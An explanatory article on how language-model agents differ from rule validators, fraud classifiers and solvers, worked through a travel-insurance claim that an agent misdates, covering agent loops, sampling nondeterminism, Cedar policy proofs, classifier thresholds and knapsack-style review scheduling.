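# Language-model agents and other automated decision components: what separates them and whether it matters

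## A system with several automated participants

Many organisations now make routine decisions using a mixture of people and programs. For example, one program reads incoming documents, another checks the result against a set of rules, a third estimates a risk, and a person reviews some of the cases before any payment is made. In recent years, these programs have begun to include language-model agents, in which a language model works out step by step what to do next. Most of the older programs contain no language model. People who build, study and regulate such systems disagree about how to separate the two groups, and about whether the distinction should affect who is responsible for mistakes, how people supervise the system, or how far anyone relies on it.

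A *participant* is any person or program whose output feeds into a shared decision or action. A *decision component* is any automated participant, whether or not it is an agent. A program that scores claims for fraud is both, while a claims officer is only a participant.

### The claims desk

Imagine a travel insurer whose claims desk has five participants, four programs and one person.

The first participant is a language-model agent, which opens the documents a customer has sent and fills in the name, policy number, date of illness and amount on the claim form. The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and predicts what is likely to follow a given text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the expert systems of the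 1980s, which drew logical conclusions from facts and rules that a developer could inspect one by one.

The form then goes to a rule validator, a program that accepts or rejects an input according to conditions that people wrote. One condition is that the illness began on or after the first day of cover. The validator receives only the form, not the hospital's letter.

Next, a fraud classifier scores the claim. A classifier is a program, usually trained on examples, that maps an input to a label or a number. This one learned from the insurer's past claims. A high score means that the claim resembles earlier frauds, but it doesn't show that the customer lied.

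A solver picks the claims that a person will review. Solvers search for values that satisfy stated constraints, often the best ones by a stated measure. The constraint here is the 60 minutes a day that the fifth participant, the claims officer, has for reviews. A claim that passes the validator and is not on the officer's list goes straight to payment.

Claim A is for €4,800 of hospital treatment, on a policy whose cover began on 10 February. The hospital's letter gives the date of illness as "02/03". The agent enters 2 March, but the hospital writes the month first and meant 3 February, a week before cover began. The validator accepts the form because 2 March is after 10 February. The classifier computes its score from the same form, including the wrong date. The solver fills the officer's hour with other claims, so the officer does not check claim A and the insurer pays €4,800 that it did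 not owe.

Every component after the agent worked as specified, but none could have caught this error. The date in the hospital's letter could be read two ways, and the form contained only one of those readings. A date in figures is ambiguous in this way on the 132 days of the year when the day is twelve or lower and differs from the month. The insurer could have written a better specification by asking the agent to copy the date exactly as the hospital wrote it, and by adding a condition that stops any claim where one reading falls before the start of cover and the other after it.

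There is a decent case that it doesn't matter whether the first error came from an agent. An ordinary text-extraction program set to read the day first would also have entered 2 March, and a clerk in a hurry might have done the same. In each case the insurer would have lost the same sum, and the extra condition on dates would have helped.

However, the agent differs from the fixed program in ways that might bear on blame or supervision. An agent with access to the other documents could have looked for a second date in the receipt or written to the hospital. No programmer chose the day-first reading for it, so there may be no setting to find and correct. The same input can also produce a different output on another occasion, which Bădică and colleagues list among the obstacles to using language models where reliability is critical. Whether any of this should change how the insurer handles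 claim A depends on details the story leaves out, such as what record the agent left and what the insurer knew about it beforehand.

Real desks are fairly similar to the imagined one. In Allianz's German pet insurance, software extracts the text of an invoice, AI models compare fields such as the invoice date and policy number with the policy data, and uncertain cases go to human experts. Fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims there in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Sending uncertain cases to people is sensible, but it would catch claim A only if the reading step flagged "02/03" as doubtful.

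The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, the family of systems that includes language models, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Back-office jobs make up 64% of the uses and include extracting data from invoices and medical reports, as the agent on the claims desk does. Inaccurate output was the risk insurers cited most. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary of the survey by the law firm DLA Piper, counts only 84 agentic uses among 957, 35 of them in the back office, and puts wider adoption in claims three to five years away.

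Travel insurance may reach end-to-end automation sooner. In a poll that the research firm GlobalData ran on trade websites in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of the insurance professionals who answered picked travel as the line most ready for it, and personal motor came second with 18.4%. A website poll is better evidence of opinion in the trade than of what the technology can do. GlobalData's analyst Beatriz Benito gives a more useful reason in Actuarial Post's *Travel insurance will automate first*, which is that travel claims rest on "objective, easily verifiable digital data". Benito's examples include flight delays and medical receipts. An insurer can look up a flight delay in a record that neither it nor the customer controls, but to learn what a hospital meant by "02/03", somebody has to notice the ambiguity and ask the hospital.

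### The word "agent"

Allianz also describes one of its systems as agentic. Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* lists seven agents. A planner starts the work, a cyber agent looks after data security, and others check the cover, match the claim with the weather, look for signs of fraud and work out the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for "a human agent", who decides on the payment. In Allianz's account of its pet claims, the customers' "agents" are people who upload documents on a customer's behalf.

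The Nemo article describes what each of the seven programs does but not how it works. A rule validator could match a claim with a weather record, and fraud scoring is typical work for a classifier. Some or all of the programs may well use a language model, but calling them agents does not show that they do.

The loose use of "agent" is much older than the current products. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word in AI research back to a 1973 paper on the "actor model", a way of building programs out of units that send each other messages. By the 1990s a field called multi-agent systems studied programs that perceive their surroundings, act on them and cooperate or compete with one another. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) recounts that the field had a standards body for communication between agents from 1996 and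 an annual conference, formed by merging earlier ones, from 2002.

The field's best-known survey, *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), describes a "weak" notion of agency with four properties. An agent operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and state. It interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language. It responds promptly to changes around it, and it takes the initiative in pursuing goals. None of these properties requires a language model, and the survey suggests picturing an agent as an ordinary software process that has them. It quotes other researchers for whom agents could be "as simple as subroutines". Some people in AI reserved the word for systems that they described in terms of belief, intention or obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings thought the disagreement was harmless as long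 as people were building useful programs, but warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term.

A year later Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions then in circulation and proposed their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. A thermostat meets this definition because it turns on the heating and then measures the warmer room. The definition does not consider complexity, so a payroll program can fail it despite being much more complicated than a thermostat. It fails because it runs once and stops, and because its output does not normally change its later input.

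Current usage of "agent" mostly assumes a language model. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, most often a language model) combined with the loop that runs it. A review of security flaws, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), explicitly excludes traditional agent systems that have no language model. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) says that "LLM agent" (for large language model) would be more precise, but keeps "AI agent" because the term is already in common use.

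Most agents on the market are built on language models, even where the definition of an agent does not require one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products, chosen for their autonomy, the complexity of their goals, their power to change things outside a conversation and their range of tasks. The criteria do not include using a language model, yet nearly all 30 products run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

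The older sense of "agent" is still in use. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) counts a system as an agent if it keeps up a goal-directed loop with its environment, whether it runs on hand-written rules or a language model. Botti goes further and regards "agentic AI" as largely a new label for what the field had studied for decades. Bădică and colleagues agree about the label but see a real change in the agents themselves. Developers wrote out the beliefs, goals and plans of the older agents, whereas the behaviour of the new ones comes largely from what a model learned in training, which nobody can simply read off. This change matters more to a claims desk than the label does, because it affects whether anyone can find out why 2 March appears on a form.

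The confusion can do practical harm. Bent worries that policy will rest on obsolete or incomplete definitions, and the travel insurer could face a small version of this problem. Suppose its board orders that a person must approve whatever an agent does. An engineer who learned Franklin and Graesser's definition would check whether each program keeps running and affects what it later senses. A reader of this year's surveys would look for a language model and apply the order only to the document reader. A manager used to Nemo's labels might apply it to all four programs, which would use up the officer's 60 minutes by mid-morning.

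The term "language-model agent" is clumsier but avoids most of this. It means a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action, sees the result and decides when to stop. From here on, "agent" alone means a language-model agent. "Chooses" and "decides" describe a computation and imply nothing about a mind. Staufer and colleagues give the same caution about verbs of this kind.

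### What it is, what it can affect, who is responsible

Fixing the word still leaves three questions that people often treat as one.

A component's kind depends on its mechanism, the way it gets from input to output. In the claims desk story, we are told that one component is an agent and the other three are programs of other kinds. With a purchased product, it can take some work to find out.

A component's connections and permissions determine what it can affect, and its mechanism doesn't reliably indicate what those are. The agent on the claims desk only fills in a form, but the date on that form can reach the payment step without anyone looking at it. The solver doesn't move money either, but its list determines which claims a person sees. Some travel policies already pay out automatically, without the customer filing a claim, when, for example, a particular flight is more than three hours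 late. The component that triggers the payment only checks a threshold, but it has direct access to the insurer's money. Nemo's seven agents have less power because they only make recommendations, and a person decides on the payout.

Responsibility for a component lies with people and organisations. For claim A, the candidates include the hospital that wrote an ambiguous date, the supplier of the agent, the staff who wrote the validator's conditions, the manager who set the officer's hour, and the insurer that put the desk together. The list can grow because insurers depend heavily on outside providers, as EIOPA found, and the maker of the model, the maker of the agent and the company that uses it may be three different firms. In Allianz's article on its Nemo project, Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, says that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with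 a claims professional". That rule is at least workable where a person decides every payout, but it is hard to apply to claim A, which the claims officer never saw.

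## How a language-model agent works

The program that entered 2 March on the form for claim A consists of a language model and a *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that runs its chosen actions and returns the results. The model can only produce text, so to open a file or fill in a form, it must write a request in a format the harness can parse.

### The work loop

A run begins when the harness assembles the *context*, all the text that the model receives. For claim A, the context contains the insurer's instructions for filling in the form, the claim number and a description of each *tool*, a function that the harness lets the model call. The model then produces text. If this text includes a tool's name and arguments, such as the title of a document to open, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model receives the longer context and produces text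 again. This cycle, the *work loop*, repeats until the model produces an answer that names no tool or the loop reaches a limit that a programmer has set.

```
context = instructions + task + tool descriptions
repeat at most 10 times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output names no tool:
        stop and return output
    if the tool and its arguments are permitted:
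        result = run(tool, arguments)
    else:
        result = error message
    context = context + result
stop and pass the case to a person
```

The limit of ten comes from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), which used it for a group of test agents. Only the line with `model(context)` calls the language model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole context every turn.

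Researchers often write the same loop as a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation, together with a rule for updating the memory:

```
a_t     = π(o_t, m_t)
m_(t+1) = U(m_t, o_t, a_t)
```

Here o_t is what the agent receives at turn t (the task, or the result of the last tool call), m_t is what it has kept from earlier turns, and a_t is the action, either a tool call or a final answer. The policy π is the model plus the code that picks words from its predictions. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) uses "~" in place of the first equals sign, because the action is usually drawn at random from several possible ones.

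In the pseudocode, the update U only adds text to the end of the context. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, argues that a good update also summarises, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions, since a context has a limited size. But Du warns that repeated compression tends to lose rare but important details. For example, a summary might turn the exact characters "02/03" into "illness in early March".

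### Claim A, turn by turn

Suppose the claims agent has one tool to list a claim's documents, one to read a document, one to fill in the form and one to check the form for gaps. Its run on claim A might go like this.

| Turn | What the model's output requests | What the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the documents | Customer's request, hospital's letter, receipt |
| 2 | Read the customer's request | Name and policy number |
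| 3 | Read the hospital's letter | Cost of treatment €4,800, date of illness "02/03" |
| 4 | Fill in the form, with 2 March as the date of illness | The saved form, showing 2 March |
| 5 | Check the form for gaps | All four fields contain a value |
| 6 | No tool, only a closing message that the form is complete | Nothing, and the form goes to the rule validator |

The model misreads the date in turn 4. Until then the context contains only the hospital's own characters, which are correct. The form needs a full date, and the model produces "2 March". The harness saves this without an error message because it is a valid date.

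From then on the context contains "02/03" once and "2 March" twice, once in the model's request and once in the saved form. A later output could still use the original to correct the date, but nothing in turn 5 makes that likely because the check covers only empty fields. The model also doesn't request the receipt in any later output, because by turn 3 the context already held a value for every field. When the loop ends, the form is passed on without the context.

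Some agents also have a long-term memory that carries over between tasks, so the error could persist after the agent finishes the claim. Du notes that one bad entry can affect many later steps. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects the date format three times, and the agent might then store a general note that this user prefers the day first. If the agent handling the claim stored a similar note that this hospital writes the day first, the note would be wrong, and the agent could apply it to every later letter from the same hospital.

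### The parts that are ordinary code

Much of an agent is conventional software. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness around a model with fixed parameters tracks the task, provides access to memory, handles the tools and verifies what they did. Harnesses also commonly enforce permissions, handle timeouts and count turns. The tools can be ordinary programs too, such as a solver or a rule validator.

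This gives programmers several places to prevent mistakes without changing the model. While building a coding agent, engineers at the AI company Anthropic found that the model made errors with relative file paths, which depend on the folder the agent is in. They changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the model then used it flawlessly. The travel insurer could likewise add a few lines of code to its form-filling tool to reject any date whose exact characters don't appear in the letter.

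### Workflows and agents

A program can use a language model without letting it direct the work. *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for Anthropic in December 2024, introduced a now common distinction between workflows and agents. In a *workflow*, "predefined code paths" connect the models and tools. In an *agent*, language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", which has added to the confusion over names. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts Anthropic's definition of an agent word for word.

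If the document reader on the claims desk were a workflow, it would open the customer's request, call the model once to extract the name and policy number, open the hospital's letter, call the model again for the date and amount, and write the answers on the form. The model could still turn "02/03" into 2 March. But the programmer would have decided in advance which documents the program opens, so it would read the receipt for every claim or for none, whereas the agent may read it for one claim but not for the next.

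Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, and thinks a single well-prepared model call is enough for many applications. Agents cost more and take longer, and Anthropic suggests them for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Copying four fields from three documents is probably not such a problem, so the insurer might have done better with a workflow. The line between workflows and agents is not entirely clear, though. In one of Anthropic's workflow patterns, a central model decides how to split a task and passes the parts to other models, which is close to Anthropic's description of an agent.

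In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison settled on a shorter definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). Willison had long avoided the word and had once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. His definition builds on "models using tools in a loop", which Anthropic's Hannah Moran offered at a conference in May 2025 (*19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*). It includes a goal because the loop needs a stopping condition. It doesn't require a separate memory because the earlier steps in the conversation already serve as short-term memory.

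Willison explains that the model requests each action and receives the outcome before it produces the next request. This excludes a script that calls the same three tools every minute until a file arrives, which Willison's sentence might cover if read literally. The core of Anthropic's distinction is the same, in that the model, not the programmer, decides the order of the steps. Vaguer definitions omit this condition. For example, in October 2025 OpenAI described an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", which arguably also describes a payroll program.

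### Why the same input can give different runs

If the insurer ran claim A again with the same documents, the six turns might come out differently. Part of the reason is deliberate. At each step the model gives a score to every *token* in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The software turns these scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random in proportion to them. The probability of token i is

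```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

where z_i is the token's score and T is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with a customer-support agent that has four possible next actions. For simplicity they treat the name of each action as one token, and they give the four names scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

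| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent looks up the order in nearly two-thirds of runs and escalates the case in a fifth of them. A different token can change which tool an agent runs, and therefore what enters the context and what happens on every later turn, whereas in a chatbot's reply it often changes only the wording.

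Sampling of this kind is still repeatable in principle. The random numbers come from a procedure that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the *seed*. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed and context will produce the same tokens if the arithmetic is also identical. They also point out that a seed does not control much of what can differ between runs. For example, a database may change between two runs, which changes the model's input.

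At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token every time. The same input can still produce different outputs, and often does, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

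According to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, the order varies in ordinary use of language models because the number of other customers varies. A server processes requests together in *batches*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The hospital's letter could therefore get very slightly different scores on a busy morning than at night. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one scores higher. The company rejects a common explanation, that graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and the order depends on which finishes first, because the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

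To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with "batch-invariant" versions, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. This made the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported a version for other serving software with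 an average slowdown of 34%.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's top-scoring token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two scores were nearly equal. Processing the text alone again changed nothing. Even this low rate matters, because an answer can contain hundreds of tokens and one change can alter the rest of the answer. They also trained models to widen the gap between the top two scores. On school mathematics problems, this reduced the share of answers that changed with the batch from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Doing the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers eliminated the changes in their test, but took roughly twice the memory and computation.

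Reusing stored calculations is a further source of variation in agents. The harness resends the growing context on each turn, so servers save time by storing their calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on 80 tool-using tasks at temperature 0, with requests sent one at a time to rule out batching. When the server recalculated everything, repeated runs matched in every token across ten combinations of model and software. When it reused stored calculations, between 36% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the combination, took a different path from the recalculated run. The first difference typically came within the first four of about ten requests.

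The runs that used stored calculations could also be repeated exactly, but only after the researchers returned the store to its earlier state. The request does not include this state, so an insurer that keeps only its requests may be unable to reproduce a run for an investigation. The study's models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and a large commercial service may behave differently.

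Yagubyan compared whole runs by giving six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, at temperature 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Date formats were among the details that varied. The arguments scored 0.72 when the request was clear and 0.52 when it was ambiguous. Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict failure, and much of it was like the difference between "Alice" and "alice". This is fair as an average, but in the travel insurer's case a variation in one argument, between 2 March and 3 February, cost €4,800.

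The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to the middle of 2026, running each task five times with the temperature at 0 wherever the model allowed it. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Scores remained low for all the models and had improved little over two years. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

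Variation can help catch errors. Suppose the model gives "2 March" a probability of 70% and "3 February" 30%. At temperature 0 the agent will misread this letter practically every time, because the two probabilities are far apart. At temperature 1, five independent readings would disagree in 83% of cases, and the insurer could send any claim with a disagreement to the claims officer. Anthropic lists a pattern of this kind, "voting", among its workflows. Repeated readings would be much less useful if the model gave 2 March a probability of 99%, since five readings would then disagree only about 5% of the time.

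### Repeatable but still open-ended

Suppose the insurer removes all of this variation by fixing the seed, using batch-invariant software, clearing the stored calculations before each run and saving copies of the documents. The agent now goes through the same six turns every time it receives claim A. But no programmer specified those turns, and nobody can tell from the code what the agent will do with tomorrow's claim, which may include a nine-page letter in Portuguese and no receipt. With four tools and ten turns, the loop allows more than a million sequences of tool calls, before counting the arguments, though most would be pointless.

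A program can also be random without being open-ended in this way. A program that selects each claim for audit with a probability of one in twenty is unpredictable, but it has only two possible outcomes per claim, and a programmer chose both. A workflow that samples the date at temperature 1 may enter different dates on different days, but it always opens the same documents in the same order.

Making an agent repeatable therefore does little to make it predictable on a new claim. Repeatability helps the insurer reproduce a fault and test whether a repair worked. The insurer has to use the harness to restrict what the agent can do on untested claims, for example by removing a tool, refusing certain arguments or lowering the limit on turns.

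## How solvers, classifiers and rule validators work

The insurer has to restrict its agent because nobody can list in advance what the agent might do. The other three programs on the claims desk are easier to describe because each takes input in a fixed format, performs one kind of computation and returns one kind of answer. Their guarantees can therefore be fairly precise. Even so, the insurer lost €4,800 on claim A, which all three programs processed correctly.

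### Rule validators

The rule validator takes the claim form and the start date of cover, which the desk's software looks up by policy number. It checks whether the illness began on or after the date cover began. Software usually stores a date as a number counted from some fixed day, so the validator only has to check whether one number is at least as large as another. In claim A, the illness began on 2 March and cover began on 10 February, so the validator outputs "accept".

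People can prove a surprising amount about rules like this if they restrict the language in which they write them. Cedar is a good example. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, designed it for authorisation, which means deciding who may do what. A Cedar rule, called a policy, either permits or forbids an action. The insurer could treat payment as an action and write its condition like this:

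```
permit (principal, action == Action::"PayClaim", resource)
when { context.coverStart <= context.illnessDate };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is the thing they want to act on, and the context holds other facts about the request. This policy applies to any principal and any resource, and tests only the dates. Cedar checks a request against every relevant policy and allows it if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. If no policy applies, Cedar denies the request.

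The Cedar policy language has no general loops, and evaluating a policy cannot change any data. Every evaluation therefore ends, the order of the policies doesn't matter, and the same request with the same data and policies always gets the same decision. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) models the language in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The paper proves, among other things, that an applicable "forbid" always overrides a "permit" and that Cedar never allows a request unless some "permit" applies. Working through the proofs exposed several bugs in the design. The program that customers run is written in Rust, so the team also compares it with the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs. These tests found nearly two dozen more bugs.

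Those proofs are about Cedar itself, but an insurer would also want to check its own rules, for example that they never allow payment for an illness that began before cover. Cedar's tools can translate a set of policies into a logical formula, and a solver then searches for a request that breaks the property. The insurer could write a second, simple set of policies that permits payment only when the dates are in the right order, and check whether its real policies allow anything that the simple ones do not. If they don't, the result holds for every possible form, whereas ordinary tests cover only the forms somebody thought to try.

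In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved in Lean that five analyses of this kind are sound and complete. "Sound" means that if the analysis reports that a property holds, no valid request breaks it. "Complete" means that any counterexample it reports is real. Both results assume that the solver is correct. Programming the shared parts took 158 hours and proving them took 505, but the five analyses then took only one day to write and prove. Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight published sets of example policies and found possible mistakes in three, such as a policy that another one made redundant.

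Mistakes in a policy can be hard to spot by reading it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a policy that permits refunds to customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". Its author meant "or", and because no customer can have both tiers, the policy permits nothing.

None of this helps with claim A, because the policy is correct and the date is wrong. The Cedar team is responsible for evaluating policies correctly, and users are responsible for writing the right ones. The application must also gather the facts and send them with each request, as the Cedar documentation explains. Cedar reads dates only in a format like "2026-03-02" and has no operators for rearranging text. Its designers omitted these operators partly because they disrupt automated reasoning, according to Cedar's *Security requirement*. Because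 of these restrictions, another program must turn "02/03" into a full date before the rule runs, and Cedar's proofs don't cover the misreading in claim A.

Sending the raw characters anyway could let through a payment that should be blocked, because Cedar skips any policy that causes an error and evaluates the rest. Suppose the insurer had one policy permitting all payments and another forbidding payment when the illness came first. A date of "02/03" would cause an error in the second policy, and the payment would go through. With the single "permit" policy above, the same error would block the payment, which is much safer. Cedar's optional checking tool would probably have caught the problem beforehand, because it rejects policies that convert text from a request into a date.

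The insurer can still write the extra condition on ambiguous dates in Cedar. A few lines of ordinary code would work out both readings from the hospital's exact characters and send them as two separate dates:

```
when { context.coverStart <= context.dayFirstDate &&
       context.coverStart <= context.monthFirstDate };
```

For claim A, the first line is true and the second is false, because 3 February is before 10 February. No "permit" applies, so the insurer does not pay.

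### Classifiers

The fraud classifier also starts from the form, but its output is an estimate. It first converts the form into a few numbers, called features, and adds them up with different weights. Suppose the insurer's classifier uses only two features:

```
z = −3.2 + 0.25 × (amount in thousands of euros)
         + 2.2 × (1 if the illness began within a week
                  of the start of cover, otherwise 0)
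```

For claim A this gives −3.2 + 1.2 + 0 = −2. The logistic function then turns z into a number between 0 and 1:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^2) ≈ 0.12
```

The insurer has set a threshold of 0.50. A claim that reaches it gets a fraud flag and must go on the claims officer's list. Claim A scored below it, so it gets no flag. If the form had said 3 February, exactly a week from the start of cover, z would have been 0.2 and p about 0.55, so the wrong date affected the score as well as the rule's result. In practice, the validator would have rejected the claim with the 3 February date first.

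Nobody at the insurer picked these weights. A training program found them using past claims that investigators had labelled 1 for fraud and 0 for honest. It measured how badly a set of weights fitted each claim with a formula called log loss, where y is the label:

```
loss = −[ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]
```

A claim with p = 0.12 has a loss of about 0.13 if it was honest and 2.13 if it was fraudulent. The training program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that lower the average loss, and stops when further changes no longer lower it. The insurer then keeps the weights fixed until it trains the classifier again.

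Many classifiers are far more complicated than this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) surveys models that return a label or score quickly instead of writing text. "System 1" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking. Some are large neural networks that can handle a new task without further training, but an insurer with plenty of records may get better results from older methods. In one comparison that Roitman describes, methods based on decision trees did better once they had about 64 labelled examples. The comparison used tables of data for tasks such as credit scoring and fraud detection.

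A classifier with a threshold can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an honest claim that gets a flag, and a false negative is a fraud that doesn't. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but usually adds false positives. Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 20 are frauds:

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are frauds (precision) | Share of frauds flagged (recall) |
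|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 18 | 162 | 10% | 90% |

The lower threshold would have flagged claim A, but it flags 180 claims in total. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 60 hours, or 60 days for an officer who has one hour a day for reviews. Overall accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the two thresholds, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 98% of these claims correctly.

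A poorly chosen threshold can also make a reasonably good classifier perform badly. Roitman describes a classifier that looks for prompt injection, the planting of instructions in a text to take over a language model that reads it. In a test on 47,611 examples, an attack scored higher than a harmless text about 87% of the time, but at its default threshold the classifier missed 64.9% of the attacks.

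If another component uses the score in a calculation, the score also needs to be calibrated. A fraud score is calibrated if about 12% of the claims that score 0.12 turn out to be fraudulent, about 30% of those that score 0.30, and so on. On the claims desk, the solver multiplies the score by the amount of the claim to estimate how much money is at risk. For claim A that is 0.12 × €4,800 = €576. If a quarter of such claims were fraudulent, the right figure would be €1,200.

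Calibration differs from accuracy. A classifier that gave all 1,000 claims a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but useless to the officer. Roitman summarises a study by Nandakishore of a fast model that judged which of several answers was best. The model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by as much as 40 percentage points. Dividing its raw scores by a fixed number, as the temperature setting does in a language model, cut the average calibration error to about six points or less on every benchmark, but on two of them its choices were still no better than guesses.

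The insurer can therefore expect a classifier to make errors at a certain rate over many claims, provided that future claims resemble those in the test, but it has no guarantee about any single claim. Future claims can stop resembling the test claims without much warning. Roitman reports that models trained mainly on English stayed above 80% accuracy when tested in Turkish, while their calibration error rose above 12%. An insurer that watched only accuracy could easily miss the rise in calibration error.

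Even a perfect fraud classifier would not have helped with claim A. The customer didn't lie, and the hospital's letter gave the true date in the hospital's usual format. The claim was ineligible but honest, so a low fraud score was correct.

### Solvers

The claims officer has 60 minutes, and three claims are waiting:

| Claim | Money at risk | Time to review |
|---|---|---|
| A | €576 | 40 minutes |
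| B | €1,800 | 35 minutes |
| C | €1,200 | 25 minutes |

None of the three has a fraud flag, so the solver is free to choose. Its input has three parts. The variables a, b and c are each 1 if the officer reviews that claim and 0 if not. The constraint limits the total time, and the objective is the amount that the solver should make as large as possible:

```
maximise    576a + 1,800b + 1,200c
subject to  40a + 35b + 25c ≤ 60
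            a, b and c are each 0 or 1
```

With three claims there are only eight possible lists. B and C together take exactly 60 minutes and cover €3,000. A and C would take 65 minutes and A and B would take 75, so A fits only on its own and covers €576. The best list is B and C, and nobody reviews A.

With 40 claims there would be about a trillion lists, so a solver needs a way to discard many at once. A common method is to calculate the most that a group of lists could be worth. Suppose the solver has already found the list of B and C, worth €3,000, and turns to the lists that include A, which leaves 20 minutes for other claims. B is the best remaining claim per minute, at about €51, so even if the officer could review part of a claim, those 20 minutes could add no more than about €1,029. With A included, the total is at most €1,605, which is less than €3,000, so the solver can discard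 every list that includes A.

If the solver finishes its search, it can guarantee that the list is optimal, which means that no other list that fits the time limit covers more risk. On a large problem, the solver may run out of computing time first and return the best list it has found, perhaps with an upper limit on how much better another list could be.

The guarantee depends on numbers supplied by people and other programs, and these often cause trouble. The €576 was an estimate of the money at risk from fraud, but the insurer was certain to lose the full €4,800 if it paid claim A. With €4,800 instead, the solver would have put only A on the list, because that is more than the €3,000 for B and C. The insurer's staff had defined risk in a way that left out honest claims with a wrong date. A solver can't find such an omission, but a person who looked at the formula might.

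### Proving that there is no better answer

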